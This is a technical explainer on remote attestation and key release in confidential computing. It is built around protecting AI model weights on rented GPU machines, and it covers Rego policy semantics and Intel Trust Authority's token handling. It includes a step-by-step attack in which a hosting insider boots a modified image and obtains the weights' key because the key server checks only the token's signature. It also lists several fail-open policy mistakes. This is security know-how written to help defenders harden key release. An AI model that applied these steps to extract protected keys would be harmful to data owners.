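# Attestation policies and key release: how acceptance rules are written, enforced and checked

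## What has to be decided before an attested machine receives a key?

Confidential computing uses hardware to run software on a machine without letting the machine's operator see the data inside. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that can be as large as a whole virtual machine, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. The processor can also sign a report of what it loaded there. Remote attestation means producing this report and having another party check it. One common use is key release, in which the owner of encrypted data keeps the decryption key on a separate server, and the server releases the key only to a machine whose report is acceptable.

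The hardware supplies hashes, version numbers and flags, but a person has to write the rules for accepting them. These rules, called attestation policies, list the acceptable hashes, set the lowest acceptable firmware version and specify which software may have which key. Several languages and cloud services exist for writing them.

### Model weights on a rented machine

Suppose a company has trained a large AI model and wants to run it on hardware it does not own. It stores the encrypted weights (the numbers that make up the model) with a cloud provider and rents a confidential virtual machine with GPUs. The machine needs the decryption key before it can answer queries. The provider's host software starts the machine and carries all its network traffic, but must never be able to read the key.

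Encrypting data on disk and on the network still leaves the weights in plaintext in memory while the model runs (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026, *C8s*). A cloud engineer with access to the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, could copy them from there. A confidential CPU solves only part of this problem, because the weights stay in the GPU's own memory for as long as the process runs. NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode that protects this memory and lets the GPU attest to its own state, but the GPU has to be paired with a CPU that supports confidential computing. The owner therefore has to check both devices. A rule that checked only the CPU's report would release the key even if the GPU's protection were switched off.

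No acceptance rule removes the need to trust that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the chips. Asad and colleagues make this assumption, though in a public cloud the company housing the machine is usually the one whose hypervisor they distrust.

### The roles

The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, better known as RFC 9334. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it prescribes no protocol or policy language. Its main terms are these:

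- **Evidence** is the set of claims that a machine (the "attester") produces about itself. In the example, the attester is the rented virtual machine.
- A **claim** is one piece of asserted information, usually a name and a value, such as "debug mode is off".
- A **reference value** is a value against which someone compares a claim, for instance the hash of an approved disk image.
- The **verifier** is the service that judges the evidence and vouches for the result.
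- The **relying party** acts on that result. Here it is the server that holds the key to the weights.

The chip manufacturer has a role too, as "endorser": its certificates vouch for the key that signs the evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues include protecting a machine-learning model among their use cases. In their example, a manufacturer ships the model inside devices and wants to hide it from the customers who own them. In the cloud, the customer owns the model and wants to hide it from the hardware's owner.

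### One request, from challenge to key

The steps are much the same everywhere. One example is the *KBS Attestation Protocol* of Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers inside TEEs. A key broker service (KBS) is a server that holds secrets and releases them to attested guests.

1. **Challenge.** The virtual machine contacts the key server, which replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use. A report that contains the nonce must be newer than the nonce, so nobody can replay an old report from a machine that has since changed. The nonce dates only the signature, however. Birkholz and colleagues note that the values inside the claims may be much older, for example because the machine recorded them at boot.

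2. **Evidence.** Software inside the TEE generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half there. It hashes the public half together with the nonce and asks the processor for a signed report that includes the hash. AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology behind many confidential virtual machines, has a 64-byte field for such guest-chosen data, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain. The same report carries the measurement, a hash that the processor builds up page by page as it loads the machine's initial memory. In a typical direct boot this covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk, the kernel command line and the starting state of the CPU. The GPU's evidence can travel alongside as additional evidence.

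3. **Signature check.** The verifier follows the certificates from the report's signature up to the manufacturer's root key and checks that none has been revoked. Success means that genuine hardware produced the report. Even this depends on the manufacturer's secrets staying secret: Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used software alone to extract the root signing seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips.

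4. **Comparison with reference values.** The measurement has to equal a hash that the owner computed in advance from the approved image. That requires a build that comes out identical byte for byte every time, since one embedded timestamp changes the hash. The verifier also checks that debug mode is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the guest-chosen field holds the expected hash.

5. **Attestation token.** The verifier records its findings in a signed document, here a JSON Web Token (a standard format for signed claims). The token also vouches for the TEE's temporary public key.

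6. **Release decision.** The virtual machine presents the token and asks for a particular secret by name. The key server then has to decide whether this result is sufficient for this secret. A machine can pass attestation and still have no right to the weights. The protocol keeps the two failures apart: a requester without valid authentication gets the web error 401, while an attested one that asks for a secret it may not have gets 403.

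7. **Encryption to the attested key.** The server encrypts the secret with a fresh symmetric key, encrypts that symmetric key to the TEE's public key and sends both. Only the private half, inside the TEE, can open the package.

The last step is necessary even over an ordinary HTTPS connection. HTTPS lets the virtual machine confirm that it has reached the right server, but it doesn't assure the server that it has reached the virtual machine, because the connection might end in a proxy on the host. The *KBS Attestation Protocol* therefore treats HTTPS alone as insufficient. If the server encrypts the secret to the attested key, anyone relaying the answer has only ciphertext. The host also cannot substitute its own public key, because the hash in the signed report would no longer match.

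*Integration of Remote Attestation with Key Negotiation and Key Distribution mechanisms* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "diversion" for attacks that redirect a key to a different or non-compliant environment, and proposes the same defence in general form. It also attaches a session identifier to each attestation result, so that a result from one exchange cannot justify a release in another. The paper is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, but its core is already common practice. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) encrypts its response to an attested request with the public key from the attestation document and leaves the plaintext field empty.

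Encrypting a secret to an attested key protects it only as well as the measurement check that comes first. An attacker can rent a genuine confidential virtual machine, load it with software that copies out the weights, and obtain a key pair bound to valid evidence. The measurement check stops this, but it only identifies the software and doesn't show that the software is safe. As Asad and colleagues describe in their SEV-SNP primer, someone who exploits a flaw in the approved guest before it requests its report can make the guest commit to a key the attacker controls. The launch measurement also doesn't cover a program that the guest downloads after boot.

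### Two policies, which may have two authors

RFC 9334 distinguishes two sets of rules that are often both called "the attestation policy". The verifier applies the *appraisal policy for evidence*, and the relying party applies the *appraisal policy for attestation results*. Each party's owner writes its policy. When the relying party holds a key, its policy is a release policy. Both policies can check whether a claim equals a reference value, falls within a range or belongs to a set, and both can compare claims with each other.

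An example from Birkholz and colleagues shows the reason for having both. A company may want assurance that a laptop is healthy before letting it onto the network, but it wants to admit only its own laptops, not every healthy one of that make. The same problem arises with the weights on a larger scale. Thousands of tenants may be running genuine, fully patched confidential machines, and a general-purpose evidence policy ought to pass them all, but only the owner's approved image should get the key.

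Either the verifier or the key server has to check that the machine is running the approved image. The verifier can do this if its policy names the approved measurement, and the key server can do it if the token includes the measurement as a claim. The RFC allows an attestation result to be anything from a yes or no to a detailed set of claims, and this choice limits what the release policy can express. A key server that receives only "compliant" cannot distinguish the approved image from any other compliant one, so it depends entirely on whoever wrote the verifier's policy.

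Two other things are also called "policy" and are easy to confuse with these. SEV-SNP reports contain a field called POLICY, whose bits record the conditions under which the guest started, including debug mode. An acceptance rule can check these bits. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a documentation page for confidential containers on its GPUs, describes an "agent security policy", which restricts what the untrusted host may ask the software inside the guest to do. NVIDIA explicitly distinguishes it from the policy that governs whether a secret is released.

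### Who carries the result

In what the RFC calls the *passport model*, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a token and shows the token to the key server. It can show the same token to other relying parties. In the *background-check model*, the virtual machine sends its evidence to the key server, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly.

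| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine sends the key server | a token | evidence |
| Who contacts the verifier | the virtual machine | the key server |
| Format that the virtual machine and key server must agree on | the token's | only a wrapper for the evidence |
| Main point to watch | the token may be old | evidence may reveal sensitive details to the key server |

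A cached token may be out of date on policy as well as on the machine's state, because the rules may have become stricter since the verifier issued it. The key server can set a maximum token age or require a fresh nonce. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a race condition always remains, because the machine or the policy can change right after the verifier signs.

An overview by Red Hat, the software company, shows both arrangements built from the same parts. Trustee, the server side of Confidential Containers, has an attestation service that acts as verifier and a key broker that acts as relying party. Usually the broker forwards the evidence to the attestation service, following the background-check model. For the passport model, an operator runs two brokers, one to issue tokens and one to hold secrets. Red Hat recommends this when separate organisations handle issuing tokens and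 holding secrets. For example, the owner of the weights might keep the key in-house and leave verification to someone else.

### The rule, the engine and the code that obeys

Whichever side holds a rule, three things have to work: the text of the policy, the policy engine and the enforcement code. The policy engine is the program that evaluates the text against the claims and returns an answer. Several of the services use engines for a language called Rego. The enforcement code then sends or withholds the key depending on that answer. Any one of the three can fail while the other two work as designed.

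If the owner's policy checks the measurement but not the debug flag, the key can go to a machine whose memory the host can inspect, even when the engine and the enforcement code work correctly. Even if the policy is sound, the engine may return an error or no value because the token lacks a claim the policy needs. The calling code then determines whether the key is released. It fails closed if it refuses the key without an explicit approval, and fails open if it releases the key unless there is an explicit denial.

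Enforcement can also fail after the engine has applied the rule correctly. Intel's *Relying party integration guide* (2023), written for users of the Intel Trust Authority verification service, lists token verification, policy evaluation and policy enforcement as separate functions of a relying party. It warns that a machine can fail all of the customer's policies and still receive a valid token if it satisfies a built-in default. The token lists which policies matched and which did not. A key server that checks only the token's signature and expiry date would therefore release the key to the weights to a machine that the owner's policy had rejected.

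One easy test is to send a request that should fail. NVIDIA's introductory exercise for Trustee ends with such a test, in which a client outside any TEE presents fake evidence and should be denied. This tests the path from request to refusal, but it cannot show that the rule would accept the right machine or reject a genuine TEE running the wrong software.

### Where each system keeps the rule

The table shows where a customer's own rule sits. "Key holder" includes an access-control service that stands directly in front of the key store.

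| System | Place of the customer's rule | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | Verifier | Intel's service evaluates the policy; the key holder must read the answer and enforce it |
| Veraison, an open-source verifier project | Verifier | Veraison issues a graded result; a separate relying party acts on it |
| Trustee (Confidential Containers) | Both | The attestation service judges evidence; the key broker applies a release policy |
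| Azure Attestation with Azure Key Vault | Both | Azure Attestation applies a policy and issues a token; Key Vault compares the token with the key's release policy |
| AWS KMS | Key holder | KMS checks the attestation document itself and applies the conditions in the key's policy |
| Google Cloud | Key holder | Google's verifier issues a token; access conditions in front of the key test its claims |

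## How does a Rego policy arrive at yes or no?

Intel Trust Authority, Veraison and Trustee all accept rules in Rego, a language for writing policies. Rego's original engine is the Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that companies mostly use to decide which API requests or configuration changes to permit. Other software sends OPA data as JSON, a common text format for names and values. The answer can be any JSON value, as OPA's *Rego design principle #1* explains, so a policy may return a number or a list of problems instead of true or false.

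### A policy for the model weights

Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) prints a sample token for a machine that combines an NVIDIA GPU with TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Reduced to three claims, with the hash shortened, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "tdx": {"tdx_mrtd": "0cc279", "tdx_is_debuggable": false},
  "nvgpu": {"secboot": true}
}
```

The first claim is the measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory. The second records whether the host can debug the machine, and the third whether the GPU started with secure boot. The owner of the weights might write this policy:

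```rego
package weights
default allow := false
allow if {
    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd in data.approved_images
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.nvgpu.secboot == true
}
```

`input` is the document that comes with the request, here the claims. `data` holds what the operator loaded into OPA beforehand. Suppose it contains a list, `approved_images`, whose only entry is "0cc279". OPA also puts the results of rules under `data`, so the calling software reads the decision from `data.weights.allow`.

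The lines between the braces form the body of the rule. OPA joins them with AND, so `allow` becomes true only if every line holds. To express OR, the author writes another rule with the same name, and only one of the rules has to succeed. A forgotten test rule such as `allow if input.test_run` would therefore release the key even if the strict rule failed. Placing a stricter rule further down doesn't help, because the order of rules has no effect. Adding `allow := false if input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable` doesn't help either, because OPA reports an error, rather than returning false, when one rule sets `allow` to true and another sets it to false.

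The `default` line supplies a value when no rule named `allow` produces one. The table works through the policy for three machines.

| | Good machine | Debug mode on | Debug claim missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement is in the approved list | true | true | true |
| `tdx_is_debuggable == false` | true | false | undefined |
| `secboot == true` | true | true | true |
| **`allow`** | **true** | **false** | **false** |
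| `allow` without the `default` line | true | undefined | undefined |

In the third column, the policy refers to a claim that is missing from the token. OPA doesn't raise an error. The comparison has no value, so the rule body fails and the rule returns its default. You can't tell from the final answer whether the machine was in debug mode or the token was incomplete.

Without the default, a policy that refuses a request returns no result instead of `false`. *Getting started with Practical Rego*, a guide by the software security company Snyk, shows such results as an empty pair of braces. Calling code that withholds the key only on an explicit `false` would then fail open and release the key. Rego also permits `default allow := true`, which grants the key whenever no rule applies.

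The good machine in the first column has the values from Intel's sample. The full sample also contains the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-measurements-match`, which is false because one of the GPU's measurements differs from the reference value. The small policy would release the key anyway, because it doesn't check that claim.

### Undefined is not false

The debug condition can take several forms that look equivalent. Open Policy Agent's official manual, *Policy Language*, states that an expression referring to an undefined value is itself undefined, including comparisons with `!=`. The keyword `not`, by contrast, succeeds when the expression after it is false or undefined.

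The next table shows four versions in the same policy, with everything else in order. The last column covers another fault that Snyk describes, in which a system supplies the text "true" where the policy expects the logical value true.

| Debug condition | Claim is false | Claim is true | Claim missing | Claim is the text "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tdx_is_debuggable == false` | grant | refuse | refuse | refuse |
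| `tdx_is_debuggable != true` | grant | refuse | refuse | **grant** |
| `not tdx_is_debuggable` | grant | refuse | **grant** | refuse |
| `not deny`, with a separate rule `deny if tdx_is_debuggable == true` | grant | refuse | **grant** | **grant** |

The table omits the prefix `input.tdx.`. Only the first version refuses in all three bad cases, because it requires a particular value. The others accept anything they don't identify as bad.

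The fourth version is a natural way to write a policy because people often think of security rules as prohibitions. `allow` and `deny` are ordinary names in Rego, so a `deny` rule blocks nothing unless another rule or the calling code takes account of it. A spelling mistake also does the most harm in this version. A misspelled claim in an `allow` rule keeps every machine from getting the key, so somebody soon investigates, whereas one in a `deny` rule keeps the rule from ever firing and can go unnoticed because every good machine still passes. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from Kubernetes, in which a rule meant to reject workloads without the required labels does not fire when the whole label field is absent.

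Errors in Rego's built-in functions have the same effect. If a function receives a malformed date or token, OPA by default treats the result as undefined and continues the evaluation. In an `allow` rule this usually leads to refusal, but a `deny` rule then produces no denial. The calling software can turn on "strict built-in errors" to stop the evaluation instead.

The behaviour of `not` also depends on the version of OPA. Suppose the owner wants to exclude GPU drivers of the 535 series and adds this line to the `allow` rule:

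```rego
not startswith(input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"], "535.")
```

Under the older semantics, the compiler moves the driver version lookup out of the negation, so it runs before `not startswith(...)` is evaluated. If the version is missing, the lookup fails, the whole rule fails, and the machine gets no key. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* calls this a "long-standing semantic issue" and describes the fix, which is to add `import future.keywords.not` at the top of the policy. The lookup then happens inside the negation, so `not` succeeds when the version is missing.

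This matches what most authors expect, but it has opposite effects on the two kinds of rule. A rule such as `deny if not startswith(...)` becomes stricter, because it now also fires when the claim is missing. The `allow` rule above becomes looser, because a machine that reports no driver version used to fail and now passes. The release notes for OPA 1.17.0, which introduced the import, recommend it for every policy that uses `not`. An owner who follows this advice in an existing release policy should first add a condition that the claim exists.

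Rego also runs on engines other than OPA. Microsoft maintains one called Regorus, written in Rust, which *regorus 0.9.1* describes as mostly compliant with OPA 1.2.0, a release that predates the new import. A test file from an earlier version of Regorus marks one case as incompatible with OPA. In that case, Microsoft expects `not [p]` to succeed when `p` is undefined, whereas OPA's older semantics made the rule fail. The same policy can therefore give different answers on different engines if they treat undefined values differently.

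### Three kinds of equals sign

Rego has three operators that resemble an equals sign. `==` compares two values. `:=` creates a local variable and gives it a value. `=` performs *unification*, which compares the two sides if both already have values. If one side is a variable without a value, unification assigns it the value that makes the two sides equal.

If a policy author wants to compare the measurement with a constant named `approved`, the outcome depends on which operator they use and whether the policy defines `approved`.

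| Line in the rule | `approved` exists in the policy | `approved` exists nowhere, e.g. after a typing error |
|---|---|---|
| `approved == input.tdx.tdx_mrtd` | compares the two | the compiler rejects the policy |
| `approved = input.tdx.tdx_mrtd` | compares the two | holds for any measurement |
| `approved := input.tdx.tdx_mrtd` | holds for any measurement | holds for any measurement |

In the bottom row, the assignment creates a new local variable that hides the constant of the same name. The line then succeeds for every machine that has any measurement, including one that runs an attacker's software. The manual advises authors to use `:=` for assignment and `==` for comparison unless they know they need unification.

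### Lists of acceptable values, and lists of GPUs

Policies often compare a claim with a list. Rego has arrays, which are ordered and use square brackets, and sets, which are unordered and use braces. The expression `accepted[x]` tests whether `x` is a member if `accepted` is a set, but fetches the element at position `x`, counting from zero, if `accepted` is an array.

Intel's sample includes `tdx_seamsvn`, the security version number of the module that manages TDX machines. An owner who accepts versions 2, 3 and 4 might write the condition `accepted[input.tdx.tdx_seamsvn]`. This works as intended if `accepted` is the set `{2, 3, 4}`. If it is the array `[2, 3, 4]`, Rego treats the version number as a position in the array, counting from 0, so versions 0, 1 and 2 pass while 3 and 4 fail. Intel's sample has version 2, which passes either way, so a test with that sample alone would not expose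 the mistake.

JSON has no sets, so moving a set of accepted values from the policy text into a JSON data file turns it into an array, and `accepted[x]` changes meaning without warning. The keyword `in` avoids the problem because `x in accepted` tests membership in both sets and arrays. On a JSON object, however, `in` checks the values but not the keys.

A machine with several GPUs raises another problem. Suppose the claims about eight GPUs arrive as a list, `input.gpus`. Either of these lines might seem to require secure boot on all of them:

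```rego
input.gpus[_].secboot == true
every gpu in input.gpus { gpu.secboot == true }
```

The first holds if *at least one* GPU qualifies. The underscore stands for any position in the list, and OPA only needs to find one that makes the line true. Snyk's guide gives the example of a policy meant to admit a user only if all connections come from company offices. The policy accepts a list of four connections even though one is remote. It would do so even if OPA read the whole list, because one match is enough. The guide attributes the result to an optimisation that stops the search at the first match, but that optimisation only saves time.

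Negative conditions have the same flaw. To exclude a faulty driver, an author may write `input.gpus[_].driver != "535.104.05"`, but this is true if even one GPU has a different driver. Open Policy Agent's manual lists this pattern as a common mistake. Each underscore can also match a different GPU. If one line requires `input.gpus[_].secboot == true` and the next requires `input.gpus[_].measurements_match == true`, two different GPUs can satisfy them even if no single GPU satisfies both. Writing `some gpu in input.gpus` and then using `gpu` in both lines applies both conditions to the same GPU.

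`every` tests all elements of a list, but it is also true when the list is empty. A machine that presents `"gpus": []` therefore passes, although one that omits the claim doesn't, because the list is then undefined. The owner of the weights should also check the number of GPUs, for example with `count(input.gpus) == 8` if the machine should have eight.

Empty collections also cause trouble with `not`. Some policies collect violations in a set, using rules such as `violations contains "debug mode is on" if ...`. If there are no violations, the set is empty, and Rego treats an empty set as true. Styra, the company that created OPA, warns in *impossible-not* that `not violations` therefore never succeeds. Testing `count(violations) == 0` works, but a missing claim still adds no violation unless a separate rule checks for it.

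### What changed with OPA 1.0

Much published Rego uses an older syntax that omits `if`, as in `allow { ... }`. OPA 1.0, released at the end of 2024, requires `if` before a rule's body and `contains` in rules that build a set. It also makes the keywords `in` and `every` available without an import.

The reason was that two almost identical rules meant different things. Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0* explains that the old rule `p.a { true }` created a set `p` containing the text "a", while `p.a.b { true }` created a nested object in which `b` was true. The developers made the compiler reject both forms so that no existing policy would silently change its meaning. Version 1.0 also prevents policy authors from naming variables `input` or `data`, which earlier versions allowed by default. A variable with either name hid the real claims from the rest of the rule.

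The line `import rego.v1` makes OPA 0.59.0 and later 0.x releases apply the 1.0 rules to a policy. It is unnecessary from 1.0 onwards, according to Open Policy Agent's *use-rego-v1*, but services that embed an engine may still require it. Intel, for example, tells customers to put it at the top of any policy that uses the newer keywords.

### Why a limited language

Rego descends from Datalog, a query language built from facts and rules, and extends it to nested JSON documents. In an example from University of Waterloo lecture slides, the facts are that Vancouver is rainy and that Waterloo is rainy and cold. The rule is that a city both rainy and cold is snowy, so a query for snowy cities returns Waterloo. In a Rego policy, the claims are the facts, the body of `allow` is the rule, and the caller's request for `data.weights.allow` is the query.

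Unlike general-purpose languages, Rego is not *Turing-complete* (able to express any computation, including one that never ends). Open Policy Agent's *Rego Design Principle #3* gives speed as the main motive for building on database query languages, because an engine can rearrange and index simple, unordered rules automatically. For a verifier that runs policies from many customers, termination matters more than speed. Snyk notes that restrictions on recursion, in which a rule depends on its own result, help to ensure that evaluation always reaches an answer.

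Evaluating a policy can still take a long time. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* describes a restricted part of the language in which evaluation time is proportional to the size of the policy, but policy authors can go beyond it. A shared service therefore needs a time limit, and the calling code has to treat a timeout as a refusal.

The core language also has no side effects. Evaluating a rule cannot write a file or alter the claims, and the same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor with the policy, the data and the claims can recompute the decision. Built-in functions weaken that guarantee. OPA's `http.send` contacts other servers, and `time.now_ns` reads the clock. Intel's service permits the clock function but does not permit `http.send`. A policy that limits the age of `attester_tcb_date`, the date attached to the platform's patch status, can therefore accept a machine's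 evidence today and refuse the same evidence next month.

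## How does Intel Trust Authority apply a customer's policy?

Intel Trust Authority is a verifier that Intel runs as a cloud service, independent of the clouds whose machines it checks. Customers upload Rego policies, and the service issues a signed token that lists the ones a machine satisfied. According to Intel's release notes (2025), the service opened to the public in September 2023 and became free in June 2025 for customers with TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud.

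### From evidence to token

In its guide to GPU attestation, Intel (2026) describes how the service handles a TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs. Together with the steps in its relying party guide, the sequence is as follows:

1. **Nonce.** The requester obtains a signed nonce from Intel, valid for 120 seconds.
2. **Evidence.** Client software in the virtual machine collects a "quote", Intel's name for signed evidence from the processor. It also collects a report and a certificate chain from each GPU through NVIDIA's driver.
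3. **Verification.** Intel's service checks the nonce and the quote. It forwards the GPU reports to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a token of its own. Intel checks the certificate behind that token and copies its claims into a section called `nvgpu`.
4. **Policies.** The service applies a built-in default policy and any policies from the customer.
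5. **Token.** Intel signs a token with the claims and the policy results. Intel's sample tokens expire five minutes after issue.

If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns an error and no token. It can run a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier instead, but that copy still fetches the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

The machine or key server that requests the token can also choose the policies by listing their IDs in the request. If the request lists none, Intel applies the policies that the customer has attached to the API key. If it lists any, the service doesn't evaluate the attached policies, according to Intel's documentation for the Go client library (Intel, 2025). A customer who attaches a strict policy to the API key therefore can't assume that the service evaluated it.

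### The default policy

Each type of TEE has a default policy that customers can neither see nor change. For TDX, the policy checks that the chain of trust behind the quote is unbroken and that the components that produced the quote are up to date. If a quote fails the policy, Intel Trust Authority issues no token. Intel tells customers never to rely on the default policy alone, because it doesn't evaluate whether the machine is trustworthy. Any operating system on a genuine TDX machine can pass it.

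The default policy also doesn't check whether the machine's patches are up to date. Intel issued the sample token in its *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) even though the token has the patch status "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories. According to Intel's *Platform TCB* (trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software on which the protection depends), Intel leaves this check to customers because it applies new patch requirements as soon as it publishes them, while cloud providers need time to update their fleets. A strict default would cut off many customers after every security update.

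### Two versions of the policy format

Version 1 has two kinds of policy. An appraisal policy returns true or false. A token customisation policy copies claims into the token under new names, for example when an existing key manager requires a particular name. Each policy applies to one type of TEE. Claims have flat names such as `input.tdx_mrtd`.

Version 2, generally available since September 2024, lets one policy cover several devices. It groups the claims by device, as in `input.tdx.tdx_mrtd` and `input.nvgpu`, and gives special meaning to three rule names:

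- **`match`** determines whether the machine satisfies the policy.
- **`export`** adds claims or fixed values to the token, whatever the outcome.
- **`exportOnMatch`** adds them only if the policy matches.

Without a `match` rule, Intel evaluates the policy as in version 1, where every true-or-false rule counts. Suppose the owner of the weights is moving from one approved image to another and writes:

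```rego
import rego.v1
old_image if input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "aaa111"
new_image if input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "bbb222"
```

No machine can satisfy both rules, so none matches. To accept either image, the owner adds:

```rego
default match := false
match if old_image
match if new_image
```

Adding `match` can also loosen a policy, because Intel still evaluates rules that `match` doesn't refer to but ignores their results. For example, if the file contains a `gpu_ok` rule that the new `match` rules don't mention, the GPU check no longer affects the outcome.

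Some version 1 policies become looser when an author moves them to version 2 without updating the claim paths. Intel's sample policy for security advisories collects the IDs from `input.attester_advisory_ids` into a set and requires every ID to be on an approved list. Version 2 puts this claim at `input.tdx.attester_advisory_ids`, so the old path has no value and the set is empty. An empty set contains no unapproved IDs, so every machine meets the condition unless Intel's validation rejects the old path on upload. A plain comparison such as `input.tdx_is_debuggable == false` fails closed after the same move.

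Intel puts all exported values into one part of the token, `policy_defined_claims`. A key server could look there for a value that `exportOnMatch` adds, but any customer can write a policy that exports the same name and value. Exported values are also a poor place for the decryption key, because Intel warns that the service is not a key store and that every administrator of the customer's account can read the policy text.

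### How a failed machine can get the key

By default, a machine that fails every customer policy still gets a token. Suppose the owner's policy has the ID W and requires the approved image. Someone at the hosting company starts a genuine TDX machine from a modified image that writes the weights to an unencrypted disk. They also need an API key for Intel's service. In a demonstration of key release for an encrypted machine-learning model, Intel (2024) keeps that key in an unencrypted configuration file for convenience, with a warning that this is bad practice. If the owner has done the same, the attack proceeds as follows:

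1. The modified machine creates a key pair and requests a token, supplying the public half as additional data.
2. The quote is genuine, so the default policy passes. Policy W returns false because the measurements differ.
3. Intel signs a token that lists W under `policy_ids_unmatched`. The attacker's public key is in the claim `attester_held_data`.
4. The key server calls `VerifyToken`, a function in Intel's Go library. The call succeeds, because the function checks the token's format and signature. In the package documentation for version 1.6.0, Intel (2024) states that it doesn't validate the claims in the token's body.
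5. The key server encrypts the key to the weights with the public key from the token, and the modified machine decrypts it.

The key server should have read the policy result, but rejecting tokens that list a failed policy is not enough. If no customer policy ran, the token contains neither `policy_ids_matched` nor `policy_ids_unmatched`, so it passes that check. An attacker can also open an Intel account and write a policy, X, that any machine satisfies. The table shows what happens under four checks.

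| What the key server requires | W matched | W failed | No customer policy ran | Only X ran, and matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid signature and expiry date | release | **release** | **release** | **release** |
| The same, and no unmatched policy | release | refuse | **release** | **release** |
| The same, and at least one matched policy | release | refuse | refuse | **release** |
| Valid signature and expiry date, and W among the matched policies | release | refuse | refuse | refuse |

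Only the last check fails closed in every case. It still depends on the text behind W being unchanged, which the key server can test with the policy hash in the token. Intel also tells relying parties to verify any nonce and confirm that the debug flag is false.

### What PolicyMustMatch changes

In April 2024 Intel added a request option called `PolicyMustMatch`, which is false by default. If it is true, the service issues a token only when all the specified policies match.

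This option helps most when the key server sends the request, because it then controls both the option and the list of policies. In the passport model, a modified machine can leave the option out, or set it and name an easier policy. Intel documents no claim that records whether the option was on, so a key server that receives a finished token can't rely on the option and still has to look for W. The option also enforces nothing if the request names no policies and the API key has none attached.

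Some documentation describes the strict behaviour as if it were the default. Intel's *Policy management* states that appraisal policies determine whether the service issues a token, which contradicts Intel's description of the default elsewhere. Secret Network, a blockchain project that offers confidential virtual machines, likewise tells users that Intel returns a token if the quote satisfies their policy and Intel's own requirements. A developer who reads either could reasonably conclude that a token means the policy was satisfied.

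According to Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024), the company's own key broker makes a second check by comparing the claims in the token with a separate policy for the requested key. The owner can list the approved measurements in that policy, so a modified machine fails this check even if its token came from a request with no customer policy. In Intel's machine-learning demonstration, the key store behind the broker applies another policy before it releases the key.

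### Limits on policies

Intel's documentation gives these limits:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Policies per subscription | 10 |
| Policies per request | 10 |
| Size of a policy file | under 10 KB |
| Size of an API request | 500,000 bytes |
| GPUs per request | 8 |
| Comments in version 2 policies | not allowed |

The file size limit comes from instructions written around version 1, and Intel gives no separate figure for version 2. A TDX measurement takes 96 characters, so a policy can hold at most about a hundred approved hashes. Policies can't contain comments, so authors have to keep their explanations in another file.

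Policies may use only a few of Rego's built-in functions. These can get the current time, parse a date, add a period to a date, count items, test whether one collection contains another and find the items two sets share. Version 2 adds `object.keys`, which lists the names in a JSON object. None of the functions search text, so a policy can't exclude every driver whose version starts with "535." and has to list acceptable versions instead. Intel's list of comparison operators also lacks `!=`.

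Policies can use only some of the claims in the token. For TDX, Intel lists the main measurement, four other measurements, the version and signer of the TDX module, the debug flag and three claims about patches. The list omits `tdx_mrconfigid`, which identifies the machine's configuration. A key server that needs to check the configuration can read this value from the token and compare it with the expected one. The list also omits `tdx_mrseam`, the hash of the TDX module, although Intel's sample policies use it. An owner who wants to use that claim should first test the policy on a machine that ought to pass.

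### A policy for a TDX machine and eight GPUs

Intel's published sample policy for several GPUs doesn't check the guest's own measurements or the number of GPUs. The following version adds both checks, using values from Intel's 2026 sample token with the hashes shortened.

```rego
import rego.v1

default match := false

match if {
    guest_ok
    gpus_ok
}

guest_ok if {
    input.tdx.tdx_mrsignerseam == "000000"
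    input.tdx.tdx_mrtd == "91eb2b"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr0 == "59dc57"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr1 == "70c3be"
    input.tdx.tdx_rtmr2 == "3142d2"
    input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable == false
    input.tdx.attester_tcb_status == "UpToDate"
}

gpus_ok if {
    input.nvgpu["x-nvidia-overall-att-result"] == true
    count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 8
    every id in object.keys(input.nvgpu.claim_details) {
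        gpu := input.nvgpu.claim_details[id]
        gpu.measres == "success"
        gpu.secboot == true
        gpu.dbgstat == "disabled"
    }
}
```

**The guest.** The first line identifies the signer of the TDX module. The next four cover the machine's software. On the large clouds, `tdx_mrtd` covers the provider's virtual firmware. Google and Microsoft publish the expected values, which many customers' machines share, so an owner who checks only this claim learns that the firmware is genuine but not which operating system started. The `rtmr` claims are measurements that the machine extends as it boots. `rtmr0` covers the firmware's configuration, `rtmr1` the boot loader and kernel, and `rtmr2` the operating system's applications.

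Intel's *Author a custom policy* (2023) recommends obtaining these values by attesting a machine known to be good and copying the claims from its token. This is convenient, but the resulting policy accepts whatever that machine was running, including any changes an attacker had already made.

Intel's sample machine would fail the last line of `guest_ok` because its patch status is "OutOfDate". An owner who can't wait for the provider to update can allow a grace period. Intel's example accepts a machine for seven months after the date of its patch level. The sample machine's patch level dates from 14 May 2025, so its grace period ended on 14 December 2025. Intel issued the token in June 2026, so the machine would fail under the grace period too.

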